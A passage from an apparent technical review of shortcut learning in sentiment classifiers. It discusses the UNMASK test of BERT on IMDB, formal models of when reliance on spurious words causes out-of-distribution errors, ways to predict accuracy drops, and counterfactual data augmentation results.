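Ravuru and Srivastava applied most of these steps to a BERT-base classifier trained on IMDB and found no reliance on any of the features they tested. They gave batches of unlabelled reviews to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and asked for superficial patterns that might go with a label without being essential to the task. GPT-4o wrote each pattern as a line of code, such as one that checks whether a review contains any of three given words. UNMASK merged duplicates, applied the statistical tests described above to a sample of 5,000 reviews, and kept the ten patterns with the best combination of odds ratio, precision and coverage.

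| Words in the pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Precision (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid, crap, sucks, terrible | Negative | 6.67 | 84 | 23.0 |
| laughable, stupid, crap | Negative | 5.54 | 84 | 9.6 |
| worst, disappoint, bored, terrible | Negative | 5.18 | 81 | 21.2 |
| bad, worst, terrible, except after "not" | Negative | 4.88 | 75 | 48.7 |
| favorite or favorites, plus a word such as "not" or "bad" | Positive | 5.67 | 84 | 6.4 |
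| superb, excellent, wonderful | Positive | 5.26 | 82 | 17.9 |
| amazing, astonishing, astonished | Positive | 5.25 | 83 | 7.2 |
| excellent, fantastic, amazing | Positive | 4.36 | 79 | 15.8 |
| brilliant, incredible, amazing | Positive | 4.32 | 79 | 17.4 |
| awesome, brilliant, fantastic and seven similar words | Positive | 4.28 | 75 | 39.6 |

The mean odds ratio is 5.14. The patterns overlap: "amazing" occurs in four of the six positive ones and "terrible" in three of the four negative ones. Some of the code also doesn't do what its description suggests. The pattern for "favorite" checks for the letters "no" anywhere in the review, including inside "know" and "another", so almost any long review meets this condition. The pattern for "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful" splits the text only at spaces, so it misses "excellent" when a full stop follows.

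Ravuru and Srivastava then tested whether BERT used the patterns. UNMASK has GPT-4o rewrite a review so that the pattern no longer applies but the label stays the same. The instructions tell GPT-4o not to just swap in a synonym, such as "dreadful" for "terrible". The code checks that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B, a model from a different developer, labels the rewritten text without being told the intended label, and GPT-4o retries rejected edits. A pattern counts as exploited if removing it lowers the probability of its label by more than three percentage points on average and the change is statistically significant.

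Eight of the ten IMDB patterns occurred often enough to test, and none met these conditions. Removing a pattern changed the probability by −0.0067 on average. An appendix reports 0.0067 as the mean absolute change. If both are accurate, removing each of the eight patterns lowered the probability slightly, since any increase would have made the two averages differ in size. The experiment used one model and one seed. In the same test on SST-2's short sentences, BERT exploited none of five patterns, and the mean change was −0.0026.

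This result doesn't show that BERT avoids shortcuts, because UNMASK didn't test any. Every word in the table expresses an opinion, such as "superb" or "terrible", apart from the negative words attached to "favorite". None of the ten is a genre, an actor or a written score, so the test doesn't show whether BERT relies on words like "horror" or "7/10". GPT-4o may have proposed some of these, and they may have ranked lower, since an actor's name appears in too few reviews to score well.

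The experiment suggests that BERT can recognise an opinion without these words. For example, an editor who has to rewrite "the acting was terrible" without "terrible" or its synonyms might write that the actors seemed to be reading from cards. A good classifier should still label the review negative. The edited review also keeps any other complaints from the original.

BERT evidently uses the information in the eight patterns, but doesn't need any one of these groups of words to get it. Ravuru and Srivastava go further and describe the patterns as correlations that models have learned to ignore, but two results contradict this. BERT trained on 19,000 reviews correctly labelled both the original and the revision in most of the crowd-edited pairs, which it couldn't have done if it ignored opinion words. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions in BERT's internal representation associated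 with the eight patterns, its accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.07% to 72.22%.

A small change in probability can also reflect a larger change in the evidence. If BERT gave a typical review a 0.99 probability of the right label, a fall of 0.0067 would lower the odds from 99 to about 59, a 40% reduction that would almost never change a label. Ravuru and Srivastava don't report the starting probabilities or the number of edited pairs for IMDB, so we can't tell how small an effect the test could have detected. One pattern in their language-inference experiment had only 27 pairs, and they calculated that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they measured.

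The quality of the edits also matters. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the right label, but those 100 came from language inference and toxic comment detection, not film reviews. If some IMDB edits weakened the sentiment, the measured change would normally be larger, so weakened sentiment can't easily explain a result near zero. A more worrying possibility is that GPT-4o preserved the label by making the remaining opinion more explicit, which would hide the effect of removing the word.

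The test detected reliance on language inference, where BERT exploited nine of ten patterns. One pattern was that the two sentences shared more than two words, and removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by an average of 15 points. This makes the null result on IMDB more credible than one from an untried method. Planting a token in the IMDB reviews would be a better check, because it would show whether the method works on texts of this length.

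### Whether opinion words are artefacts

Ravuru and Srivastava say they expected to find no artefacts, because sentiment words correlate with the label by expressing the sentiment that the task measures. In language inference, by contrast, two sentences can share many words whether or not one follows from the other. On this view, a word's association with the label counts as an artefact only if the two have no logical connection.

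Gardner, Merrill and colleagues take a stricter view in *Competency Problems* (2021). (The first author also led the work on contrast sets.) They argue that in tasks which require an understanding of language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. "Amazing" should not by itself give any information about sentiment, because the rest of the sentence may negate it or make it sarcastic. For two equally common labels, this means that every word $w$ should satisfy

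$$\Pr(\text{positive} \mid w \text{ occurs}) = \frac{1}{2}$$

All ten patterns in the table fail this condition, since their precision is between 75% and 84%. In a large enough dataset, nearly every word would fail it. Suppose 52% of the reviews that contain some word are positive. The excess over 50% is only 0.4 standard errors with 100 such reviews, too few to notice, but four standard errors with 10,000. A dataset can therefore look free of artefacts merely because it is small.

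The stricter view is based on a sound idea. If "amazing" occurred equally often in positive and negative reviews, a classifier would have to use the context to do well. Edited reviews partly balance a dataset in this way, because each pair repeats most of its words under both labels. But when editors made positive reviews negative, "great" and "good" were among the words they removed most often, and "bad" was among those they inserted. The edits therefore balance the words that editors leave alone, but keep or strengthen the association between the words they change and the labels.

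The condition is implausible for real reviews, though. People mostly write "terrible" when they dislike something, on Yelp and Amazon as well as on IMDB. If "terrible" is the only legible word in a review, a reader should guess that the review is negative. A classifier that didn't would make more errors, including on text from new sources. The association comes from how people use the word, whereas the usual complaint about "horror" is that its association comes from how the data was collected.

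Ravuru and Srivastava's explanation isn't sufficient either. In their experiment on toxic comments, one pattern consisted of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are surely part of what makes a comment toxic, just as "terrible" is part of what makes a review negative. Yet removing that pattern, together with any others present, lowered BERT's probability of the toxic label by 66.8 points, and UNMASK classed it as an exploited shortcut. So the test measures whether the classifier still gets the answer when the text expresses the same thing differently, and doesn't separate words that express the label from words that merely accompany it. BERT apparently handles such rewording well for opinions about films and badly for insults.

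A more useful question for a tester is how each word should affect the prediction in its context. Changing "horror" to "crime" should never change the label, so every flip counts against the classifier. "Terrible" should affect the prediction, but the effect should depend on the words around it. A fair test of it would use sentences with a favourable verdict, such as "I expected a terrible film and was wrong". Words like "predictable" and "minutes" express an opinion in some reviews but not in others, so the tester has to judge each occurrence separately, for instance by the probability of necessity described earlier.

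## When shortcut reliance predicts failure

A classifier can rely on shortcuts and still label new reviews correctly. Whether this reliance causes errors depends on how much other evidence the classifier has and how the link between the shortcut and the label changes in the new reviews.

### A small model of the score

The following model is an illustration, not an experimental result. Suppose a classifier adds up the evidence for a review's correct label and gets the review right if the total is above zero:

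$$\text{score} = s + r\,b$$

Here $s$ is the evidence from sentiment words, and $b$ is the evidence from shortcuts in the training reviews. The number $r$ measures how much of the shortcuts' link to the label remains after the change. It is 1 if the link is intact, 0 if it is gone, and −1 if it is reversed.

| Link between shortcut and label | $r$ | Score if $s = 0.6$, $b = 0.9$ | Score if $s = 0.2$, $b = 0.9$ |
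|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Gone | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Reversed | −1 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

The classifier relies on the shortcuts equally in every row but makes an error only in the last. In general, errors begin when $r$ falls below $-s/b$. This threshold is about −0.67 when $s$ is 0.6 and about −0.22 when $s$ is 0.2. If $s$ is larger than $b$, even a complete reversal causes no errors.

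The editing test described earlier supplies two of the three numbers. If removing the shortcuts lowers the log-odds of the correct label from 1.5 to 0.6, then $b$ is 0.9 and $s$ is 0.6. The third number, $r$, is a property of the test reviews. For a single word, and equally common labels, a tester can estimate it from counts. Let $p$ be the share of training reviews containing the word that have its usual label, and $q$ the same share in the test reviews:

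$$r = \frac{2q-1}{2p-1}$$

In the invented counts used earlier, 60 of the 90 training reviews with "horror" were negative, so $p$ is 0.67. If 60% of the test reviews with "horror" are negative, $r$ is 0.2/0.33, or 0.6. If the word also becomes rarer, it contributes even less to the average score.

The same average score can come with different accuracies, though. Suppose $r$ is 0 because the test reviews contain no shortcuts. Every review then scores 0.6, and the classifier gets them all right. Suppose instead that $r$ is 0 because every review contains a shortcut, but only half of the shortcuts point the right way. Half the reviews then score 1.5 and the other half −0.3. The average is still 0.6, but accuracy is 50%.

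For single words, $b$ can exceed $s$. In Wang and Culotta's film-review classifier, "Seagal" had a larger weight than "failure", so a favourable sentence about Steven Seagal would need an opinion word stronger than "failure" to be classified as positive. The model of $b$ and $s$ is less suited to words such as "not", which aren't shortcuts but also don't add a fixed amount of sentiment evidence.

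### What each test does to the score

Editing reviews to reverse their sentiment puts $r$ near −1. For example, if editors leave "horror" in place while reversing the labels, 60 negative and 30 positive reviews containing the word become 30 negative and 60 positive ones, so $q$ equals $1-p$ and $r$ is exactly −1. These tests are therefore the most likely to turn reliance into errors, but the edits can also help a classifier on individual reviews. In a favourable review of a horror film, "horror" counts against the correct label before the edit and in favour of it afterwards. This may be why BERT classified only the edited version correctly in about 30 of the 488 expert-edited pairs.

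In restaurant reviews, $r$ may be near 0 for genres and actors because diners rarely mention them, but other shortcuts, such as "minutes", can reverse. Shortcuts can also survive a change of domain. If product reviewers write "4/10" when disappointed, a classifier that depends on written scores will do well on their reviews, and the test won't reveal the dependence.

Unfamiliar vocabulary also shrinks $s$. Suppose a tweet expresses its opinion in slang that the classifier hardly recognises, so that $s$ falls from 0.6 to 0.2. At $r=-0.3$, the score falls from 0.33 to −0.07, and a mild reversal that caused no error on film reviews now causes one. The classifier might still have been correct if only the sentiment evidence had weakened or only the shortcut had reversed, so it is hard to attribute a drop in accuracy on tweets to one cause.

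Synonym attacks also mostly reduce $s$, but they may leave $r$ unchanged. If an attack replaced only opinion words in a review with $b=0.9$ and $r=1$, it would have to push $s$ below −0.9 to change the label, so reliance on shortcuts would protect the classifier. This protection is unreliable because real attacks can also replace the shortcut words.

### A formal model with two features

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, works out when training produces a classifier that fails in this way. In the paper's model, each text has two features, and each feature points to one of two equally common labels. One feature is a stable signal, such as sentiment, which is right with probability $(1+\gamma)/2$ in every source of text. The other is a shortcut, which is right with probability $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ varies between sources. The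 classifier is logistic and is trained with a penalty on large weights.

If the stable signal is always right ($\gamma=1$), the average score is

$$w_Z + \rho\,w_S$$

where $w_Z$ and $w_S$ are the weights of the signal and the shortcut. This has the same form as $s+rb$. Li proves that a positive correlation in training always gives the shortcut some weight, but less than the stable signal. The classifier is therefore right on every source, even one where the shortcut always points the wrong way. It relies on a shortcut and never fails.

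The result changes when the stable signal is sometimes wrong, as it is when a reviewer is being sarcastic. If the shortcut's average correlation with the label in training exceeds $\gamma$, the classifier switches to following the shortcut whenever the two features disagree. Li simulated this with $\gamma=0.55$ and a training correlation of 0.80. The formulas give these accuracies:

| Source | Shortcut correlation $\rho$ | Following the shortcut (%) | Following the stable signal (%) |
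|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.80 | 90.0 | 77.5 |
| Favourable test | 0.70 | 85.0 | 77.5 |
| Unfavourable test | −0.30 | 35.0 | 77.5 |

The same trained classifier is more accurate than the stable signal on one test and less accurate than guessing on the other. Following the shortcut lowers accuracy relative to the stable signal only when $\rho$ in the test is below $\gamma$, and accuracy falls below 50% only when $\rho$ is negative. For example, at $\rho=0.2$ the classifier would score 60%, which is better than guessing but 17.5 points below the stable signal.

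More training data from the same source doesn't help. For a learner that picks whichever of the two rules does better on the training texts, Li shows that the probability of picking the shortcut is at least $1-e^{-n\Delta^2/8}$, where $n$ is the number of texts and $\Delta$ is the amount by which the training correlation exceeds $\gamma$. With the values in the table, this probability is at least 54% for 100 texts and at least 99% for 600.

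Li's model covers only a narrow case in which there is one shortcut, both features are binary, and their errors are independent. A classifier with two such features has to follow one of them whenever they disagree, so its behaviour switches all at once. A real review has many opinion words and many possible shortcuts, and a classifier can follow the sentiment in one review and the shortcuts in the next. The only experiments are simulations of the model itself, and Li warns against using it in place of testing real classifiers. The model is useful for showing that a shortcut's correlation in training, the classifier's use of it, and errors on new text are three separate things to measure.

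### Whether measured reliance forecasts a drop

No published study seems to have measured shortcut reliance in many sentiment classifiers and correlated it with their drops in accuracy on new text. Papers usually assume the connection. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, for example, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) give the example of a classifier that learns to treat "performances" as a sign of a positive film review, and say that relying too much on such shortcuts lowers accuracy on out-of-distribution data.

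Kaushik and colleagues tested five types of classifier. Each type's accuracy after training only on the passages that editors left alone is a crude measure of how much it can learn from shortcuts. Across the five types, this measure has a rough correlation of 0.89 with the drop in accuracy from original to revised reviews, 0.89 with the drop from IMDB to Twitter, and only 0.16 with the drop from IMDB to Yelp.

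Five classifiers are too few to support a strong conclusion, and the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.99. The pattern also depends on the difference between the two classifiers with general training, which learned nothing measurable from the unedited passages, and the three without it. The order is reversed among those three, where the Bi-LSTM learned the most from the unedited passages but had the smallest drop on the revisions. General training may reduce both shortcut reliance and the drops on the revisions without one causing the other.

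The comparison of BERT and RoBERTa by Ravuru and Srivastava has the same problem with even fewer models. In language inference, they found that BERT exploited nine of ten shortcuts and RoBERTa only six. RoBERTa also did far better on HANS, a test set in which word overlap between two sentences often suggests the wrong answer (74.5% against 52.4%). That looks like a successful forecast, but the three shortcuts that only BERT exploited were signs of contradiction, and HANS tests overlap. In toxic comment detection, both models exploited all ten shortcuts. Yet RoBERTa scored 3.3 points lower than BERT on the group of comments where each did worst. A count of exploited shortcuts evidently isn't enough to rank two models. (Their sentiment experiments don't help here, because they included only BERT.)

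The most thorough comparison comes from another task, question answering. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested five popular downloadable models and some of their own, all trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions to be answered from a passage. For each of five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question, they split SQuAD's validation examples into those the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't. They measured reliance on the shortcut as the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second.

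They then ranked the models by average reliance and by accuracy on each of several datasets, and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of models in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A $\tau$ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a $\tau$ of 0 means half the pairs are in the opposite order. The last column below gives the average reliance on the same shortcuts for RoBERTa-large models trained on each dataset in turn.

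| Dataset | $\tau$ with the reliance ranking | Pairs in the same order (%) | Reliance after training on it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 90.5 | 15.28 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88.0 | 2.79 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 87.5 | 3.09 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 85.0 | 3.17 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 62.5 | 16.21 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 54.5 | 3.22 |

(A second table in the same paper gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA, which doesn't affect the argument.)

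Shortcut reliance strongly predicts how models will rank on TriviaQA but barely predicts how they will rank on NaturalQuestions. Choosing the best model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could also mean choosing one whose average reliance was 23% higher than that of the least reliant model. A good score on unfamiliar data therefore doesn't prove that a model avoids shortcuts.

Štefánik and colleagues attribute this partly to shortcuts that the datasets share. In the terms used above, $r$ stays close to 1, and reliance does no harm. But shared shortcuts can't explain the whole table. TriviaQA must contain the same shortcuts, because training on it produced almost five times as much reliance as training on SQuAD, yet its ranking agreed best with the reliance ranking. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that the unusual formatting of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions may matter more, because a model's score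 on those datasets depends on how well it handles the format.

Models that rely less on shortcuts also tend to be more accurate on ordinary SQuAD questions, as the 0.70 for SQuAD itself shows, so they may rank higher on TriviaQA just because they are better models. To test whether shortcut reliance itself matters, researchers would need to compare models with equal SQuAD accuracy but different reliance, and they would need to do the same kind of comparison for sentiment classifiers.

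A tester can also check whether shortcut reliance predicts errors on single reviews. If a classifier relies on "horror" as a sign of an unfavourable review, it should mislabel favourable reviews that contain the word more often than those that don't. Ravuru and Srivastava use this comparison to screen suspected shortcuts before editing any text. They note that a difference could have another cause. Favourable reviews of horror films may, for instance, be more ironic than other favourable reviews. A stricter check would estimate $s$ and $b$ for each original review by editing it, predict an error on the revision wherever $b$ exceeds $s$, and count how often the prediction is right. Nobody seems to have published such a check for IMDB.

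### In-distribution accuracy as a predictor

Accuracy on ordinary IMDB reviews is much easier to measure than reliance, and in some fields it is an excellent predictor. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained over 3,000 image models and compared their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images. They plotted the accuracies on a scale that stretches the regions near 0% and 100%, so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 70% to 71%. On this scale, the models fell close to a straight line:

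$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}})$$

where $a_{\text{old}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ are the accuracies and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For most of the shifts where they found a clear line, it accounted for at least 94% of the variation between models. Changing a model's size, the amount of training data or the length of training moved it along the line but not off it.

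One exception was tissue images from a new hospital. Models that scored 95% on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on the new ones, on the same task, and averaging over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. Anyone testing an IMDB-trained classifier therefore needs to know which of these patterns film reviews follow.

The ten IMDB-trained models of Hendrycks and colleagues fall in between. Their accuracies on IMDB and SST-2 have a correlation of 0.61 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.90), or 0.25 among the seven that aren't pretrained transformers. Without the LSTM that used word2vec vectors, the correlation among the other nine models is 0.84. These calculations use plain percentages and one training run per model, so they can't show whether sentiment models follow a line with an occasional outlier or no line at all.

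A straight-line relationship between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on new text is more plausible within one family of models, as Yuan and colleagues found for sentiment. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, their benchmark also produced bent lines and V shapes, which must have come from the other tasks. In a V shape, accuracy on the new text first falls and then rises as in-distribution accuracy increases. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) collects cases where one accuracy falls as the other rises. Shortcuts are one possible cause, because giving "horror" more weight raises accuracy where the word's link to sentiment is intact and lowers it where that link has reversed.

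*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compares the robustness of models with equal in-distribution accuracy. To match accuracies, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on samples of different sizes from IMDB or SST-2 and interpolated between the results. Among models equally accurate on familiar reviews, larger BERT models did better on unfamiliar reviews on average. But when trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDB, larger models did worse than smaller ones of equal SST-2 accuracy. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length, since training on single sentences doesn't teach a model to handle paragraphs.

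In theory, a model that sees fewer labelled training reviews should pick up fewer of their shortcuts and so do better on other reviews. In tests of this idea, fine-tuning with a written prompt improved average accuracy on unfamiliar reviews when models were compared at equal in-distribution accuracy, but the advantage disappeared after about 130 labelled examples. Models that saw no labelled examples did no better than the trend for prompted fine-tuning would predict, and sometimes did worse. A model can therefore misread an unfamiliar review even if it never learned IMDB's shortcuts from labels. The models tested date from 2022 or earlier, so the size of these effects may have changed.

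### Confidence and the detection of unfamiliar text

A classifier's confidence is available for every review without extra work, but it is least useful as a warning when the classifier relies most on the shortcut. If the classifier in the small model is logistic, the scores of 1.5, 0.6 and −0.3 correspond to 82% and 65% confidence in the right label and 57% in the wrong one, so low confidence would be a useful warning. With $b=4$ instead of 0.9, a complete reversal gives a score of −3.4, and the classifier is 97% confident in the wrong label.

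*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested whether a classifier's confidence can be used to detect its mistakes. On IMDB, a linear classifier that averages word vectors mislabelled 11.9% of the test reviews. In random pairs of one correctly labelled and one mislabelled review, it was more confident about the correctly labelled one 82% of the time. But its average confidence in its wrong labels was 74%. Confidence can help decide which reviews a person should check first, but a confidence of 74% doesn't mean the label has a 74% chance of being right.

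They also checked whether low confidence identifies text from other sources. The classifier was more confident about an IMDB review than about a customer's product review in 95% of comparisons, and more confident than about an extract from a professional film review in 94%. Similar word-average models that Hendrycks and colleagues later trained on SST-2 did much worse, ranging from little better than chance to moderately better, depending on the word vectors. The experiments used different training data and different outside text, so the reason for the gap isn't clear. The IMDB experiment does show that familiar praise and complaint don't always make reviews from elsewhere hard to flag.

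Recognising unfamiliar text is a different task from predicting errors. A classifier may label a product review correctly with 62% confidence, the average in this experiment, and mislabel a revised IMDB review without any sign that the text is unusual. Results also depend on which texts are treated as unfamiliar. *Semantic Role Labeling Guided Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) follows a benchmark that doesn't treat IMDB and SST-2 as unfamiliar to each other, because both are sentiment datasets. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a method can detect a move from long reviews to single sentences. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) has a more relevant design. It evaluates confidence estimates on held-out film reviews, on 4,750 tweets with the neutral ones removed, and on shuffled versions of both.

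Shortcuts make unfamiliar images harder to detect. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) tested classifiers on unfamiliar images that contained a shortcut from training but not the feature that should determine the label. For example, a classifier that had to judge hair, with gender as the shortcut, was tested on images of bald men. In one set of results, the detector's average false-positive rate was 37% for unfamiliar images without the shortcut and 74% for those with it. Detection also got worse as the shortcut became more strongly correlated with the label in training. The equivalent for film reviews would be a plot summary that mentions Spielberg but expresses no opinion. A classifier that relies on the name might confidently label it positive.

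### Estimating the drop without labels

A fall in average confidence on the new text suggests a drop in accuracy, but doesn't give its size. Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, estimated the size from other sources that had labels. Suppose an IMDB classifier's average confidence falls by 2 points and its accuracy by 3 points on book reviews, and that confidence falls by 6 points and accuracy by 9 points on appliance reviews. A straight line through these invented results predicts a 6-point drop in accuracy on a new source where confidence falls by 4 points.

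Elsahar and Gallé tested ways to predict the performance drop of LSTM sentiment classifiers on 23 sources (IMDB, Yelp and 21 categories of Amazon reviews), which gave 506 pairs of training and test sources. Always guessing the average drop was wrong by 5.2 points on average, while the best predictor was wrong by 2.15. This predictor uses a second classifier to distinguish the two sources using the sentiment classifier's internal representations. The easier the sources are to distinguish, the larger the predicted drop. Elsahar and Gallé found the error acceptable with as few as three labelled sources. The relation between how easily the sources can be distinguished and the size of the drop differed across training sources, so a tester has to fit a line for the IMDB classifier instead of using one from a paper.

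Testers can also estimate accuracy on new data from how often classifiers agree, which doesn't require labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when models' accuracies on old and new data follow a line closely, the rates at which pairs of models give the same answer also follow a line, with almost the same slope and intercept. If one pair of IMDB classifiers agrees on 90% of IMDB reviews and 80% of tweets, and another pair on 94% and 86%, the slope is 1.5. A classifier with 92% accuracy on IMDB should then score about 83% on the tweets. (A real test would use more pairs and the stretched scale.) When accuracies didn't follow a line closely, agreement rates didn't either, so the tester has some warning that the estimate may be unreliable. The method is still risky when models rely on shortcuts, because classifiers that all learned the same shortcut will agree with each other when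 they are all wrong.

| Predictor | Labels needed from the new source |
|---|---|
| Shortcut reliance | None to measure $b$, but some to estimate $r$ |
| In-distribution accuracy | None to rank models, but several models' accuracies on the new source to fit a line |
| Agreement between classifiers | None |
| Confidence in a single review | None |
| Fall in average confidence, or ease of telling the sources apart | None, but labels from a few other sources |

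The methods that need no labels have trouble when a shortcut reverses, because unlabelled reviews don't show whether those containing "horror" are still mostly negative. For example, a line fitted to book and appliance reviews can't be expected to predict the drop on the revised reviews.

Labelling some of the new text often takes less work than these methods. For a classifier with an accuracy of about 85%, a random sample of 180 labelled reviews gives an estimate that is wrong by about 2.1 points on average, which matches the best predictor of Elsahar and Gallé. The sample is less useful for estimating $r$ for a particular word, because it may contain few reviews with that word. If "horror" occurs in 9% of the reviews, only about 16 in the sample will contain it. The tester can search the new source for more reviews that contain the word and label those separately.

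## Training a classifier that holds up better

Retraining a classifier on more reviews from the same source does little to correct a known shortcut, because those reviews will contain it too. A general penalty on large weights doesn't help much either. Wang and Culotta varied the strength of such a penalty ten-thousand-fold in a word-count classifier, and the classifier's accuracy on the crowd's revised reviews stayed between 57.8% and 61.7%. The methods that work better either add reviews in which the shortcut suggests the wrong label or change how much the existing reviews count in training.

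### How reversed pairs cancel the weight on unedited words

Counterfactual augmentation adds edited reviews with reversed labels to the training data. Wang and Culotta explain its effect with the earlier negative sentence about a free book that sounded "boring" and its positive version, in which the book sounded "interesting". Suppose a logistic classifier starts with every weight at zero, so it gives both sentences a 0.5 probability of being positive. With a step size of 1, one round of training changes the weight of a word $w$ by

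$$\Delta\theta_w = \sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,x_{iw}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the positive sentence and 0 for the negative one, $p_i$ is the predicted probability of a positive label, and $x_{iw}$ is 1 if sentence $i$ contains the word.

| Word | Change from the negative sentence | Change from the positive sentence | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| boring | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| interesting | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |

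If the classifier had been trained on only the negative sentence, it would have given "free" the same weight as "boring". With both sentences, the next round gives the negative sentence a 0.38 probability of being positive and the positive sentence 0.62. The weight of "boring" falls by another 0.38, the weight of "interesting" rises by the same amount, and the changes to "free" cancel again. They cancel in every later round because the two errors are always the same size.

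In a real dataset, the cancellation is only partial. When Wang and Culotta added automatically edited sentences to their data, the weight of "free" shrank from −1.41 to −0.919, because not every review containing the word had a reversed partner. The weight of "movie", a word associated with low ratings, moved from −0.236 to 0.028. The weights of opinion words moved further from zero, with "terrible" going from −1.283 to −2.336 and "awesome" from 0.584 to 1.838.

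Kaushik and colleagues saw the same effect with human edits. In an SVM trained on the originals and revisions together, "horror" and "romantic" stopped being predictive. The method depends on editors leaving such words in place when they change a review's sentiment. If an editor turns "a dull horror film" into "a superb romance", "horror" still appears only under the negative label, so the classifier can still learn to treat it as a sign of a negative review.

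### Gains at equal data size

Adding revised reviews also enlarges the training set, which alone could improve a classifier. To separate the two effects, Kaushik and colleagues compared classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews with classifiers trained on 1,707 originals and their 1,707 revisions. Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent, first without the revisions and then with them.

| Classifier | IMDB | Revised | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
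|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 85.1 → 83.7 | 54.3 → 87.3 | 74.7 → 77.1 | 61.2 → 66.5 | 81.8 → 87.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.4 → 86.1 | 48.2 → 91.2 | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| Bi-LSTM | 80.4 → 81.5 | 59.6 → 92.0 | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
| ELMo | 82.4 → 85.0 | 61.1 → 92.0 | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 |
| BERT | 90.2 → 88.5 | 86.1 → 95.1 | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

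BERT gained 9.0 points on the revised reviews, 5.1 on Amazon, 3.6 on Twitter and 4.1 on Yelp. The Bi-LSTM, which started from much lower scores, gained 16.8 points on Amazon, 13.4 on Twitter and 8.2 on Yelp. ELMo lost 0.7 points on Amazon, the only loss outside IMDB, and gained 0.5 on Twitter.

The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are better evidence of robustness than the larger gains on the revised reviews. Crowd workers wrote the revised training and test reviews under the same instructions, so a classifier can improve its score on the revised test reviews by learning how these workers write. That would help less on Amazon reviews, which customers wrote without those instructions. After augmentation, BERT was 6.6 points more accurate on the revisions than on the originals, which suggests that it did learn some of the workers' habits.

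The classifiers lost little accuracy, if any, on ordinary IMDB reviews. BERT lost 1.7 points, which is within the sampling error for 488 reviews, and three of the five classifiers improved. When Kaushik and colleagues added the 1,707 revisions to 19,000 originals instead, no classifier lost accuracy on the original reviews. BERT scored 93.2% on those whether or not its training data included the revisions, and adding the revisions raised its accuracy on revised reviews from 88.3% to 93.9%.

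The larger mixture worked badly for the simpler classifiers, though. The SVM's score on the revised reviews fell from 87.3%, when revisions made up half of its training data, to 76.2%, and naive Bayes fell from 91.2% to 48.4%. The larger mixture had only one revision for every eleven originals, so the unpaired originals kept pushing the weight of "horror" towards the negative label. Someone with many originals and few revisions should therefore count each revision more heavily in training.

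At the crowd workers' pace and pay, writing 1,707 revisions takes about 142 hours and costs about $1,110, not counting the discarded second revisions or the time spent checking.

### Whether the edits cover enough

The cancellation affects every word the editors leave alone, including opinion words. Suppose all the favourable training reviews contain "superb" and "gripping", and editors reverse them by changing only "superb". "Gripping" then appears equally often under both labels, and its weight cancels just as the weight of "free" did. The classifier learns to ignore a word of praise, and has no basis for classifying a tweet that says only that a film was gripping. Editors would seldom leave such a strong word in a negative review, but they do leave milder ones, such as the "shocking" ending in the review with hardly any action.

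*CORE* reports that Joshi and He (2022) found that augmentation works only if the edits change a variety of predictive features. A narrow range of edits can worsen a model's biases and leave it unprepared for other kinds of edit.

In defence of the method, *Robustifying Sentiment Classification by Maximally Exploiting Few Counterfactuals* (De Raedt, Godin and colleagues, 2022) cites later work by Kaushik and colleagues as confirming that reliance on spurious patterns lowers sentiment accuracy on text from other sources. If so, reducing that reliance can help even when the classifier also loses some valid cues, provided the gain is larger than the loss.

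The benefit was clearly larger for the five classifiers in the table above. The evidence from a stronger model is mixed. Howard and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-base with two amounts of human-edited sentences added. The figures are average accuracies in percent.

| Edited sentences added | IMDB | Revised | Contrast set | SST-2 | Twitter | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.22 | 92.07 | 86.85 | 90.30 | 77.94 | 90.35 | 94.71 |
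| 2,203 | 93.09 | 96.06 | 92.81 | 90.99 | 80.30 | 91.87 | 94.52 |
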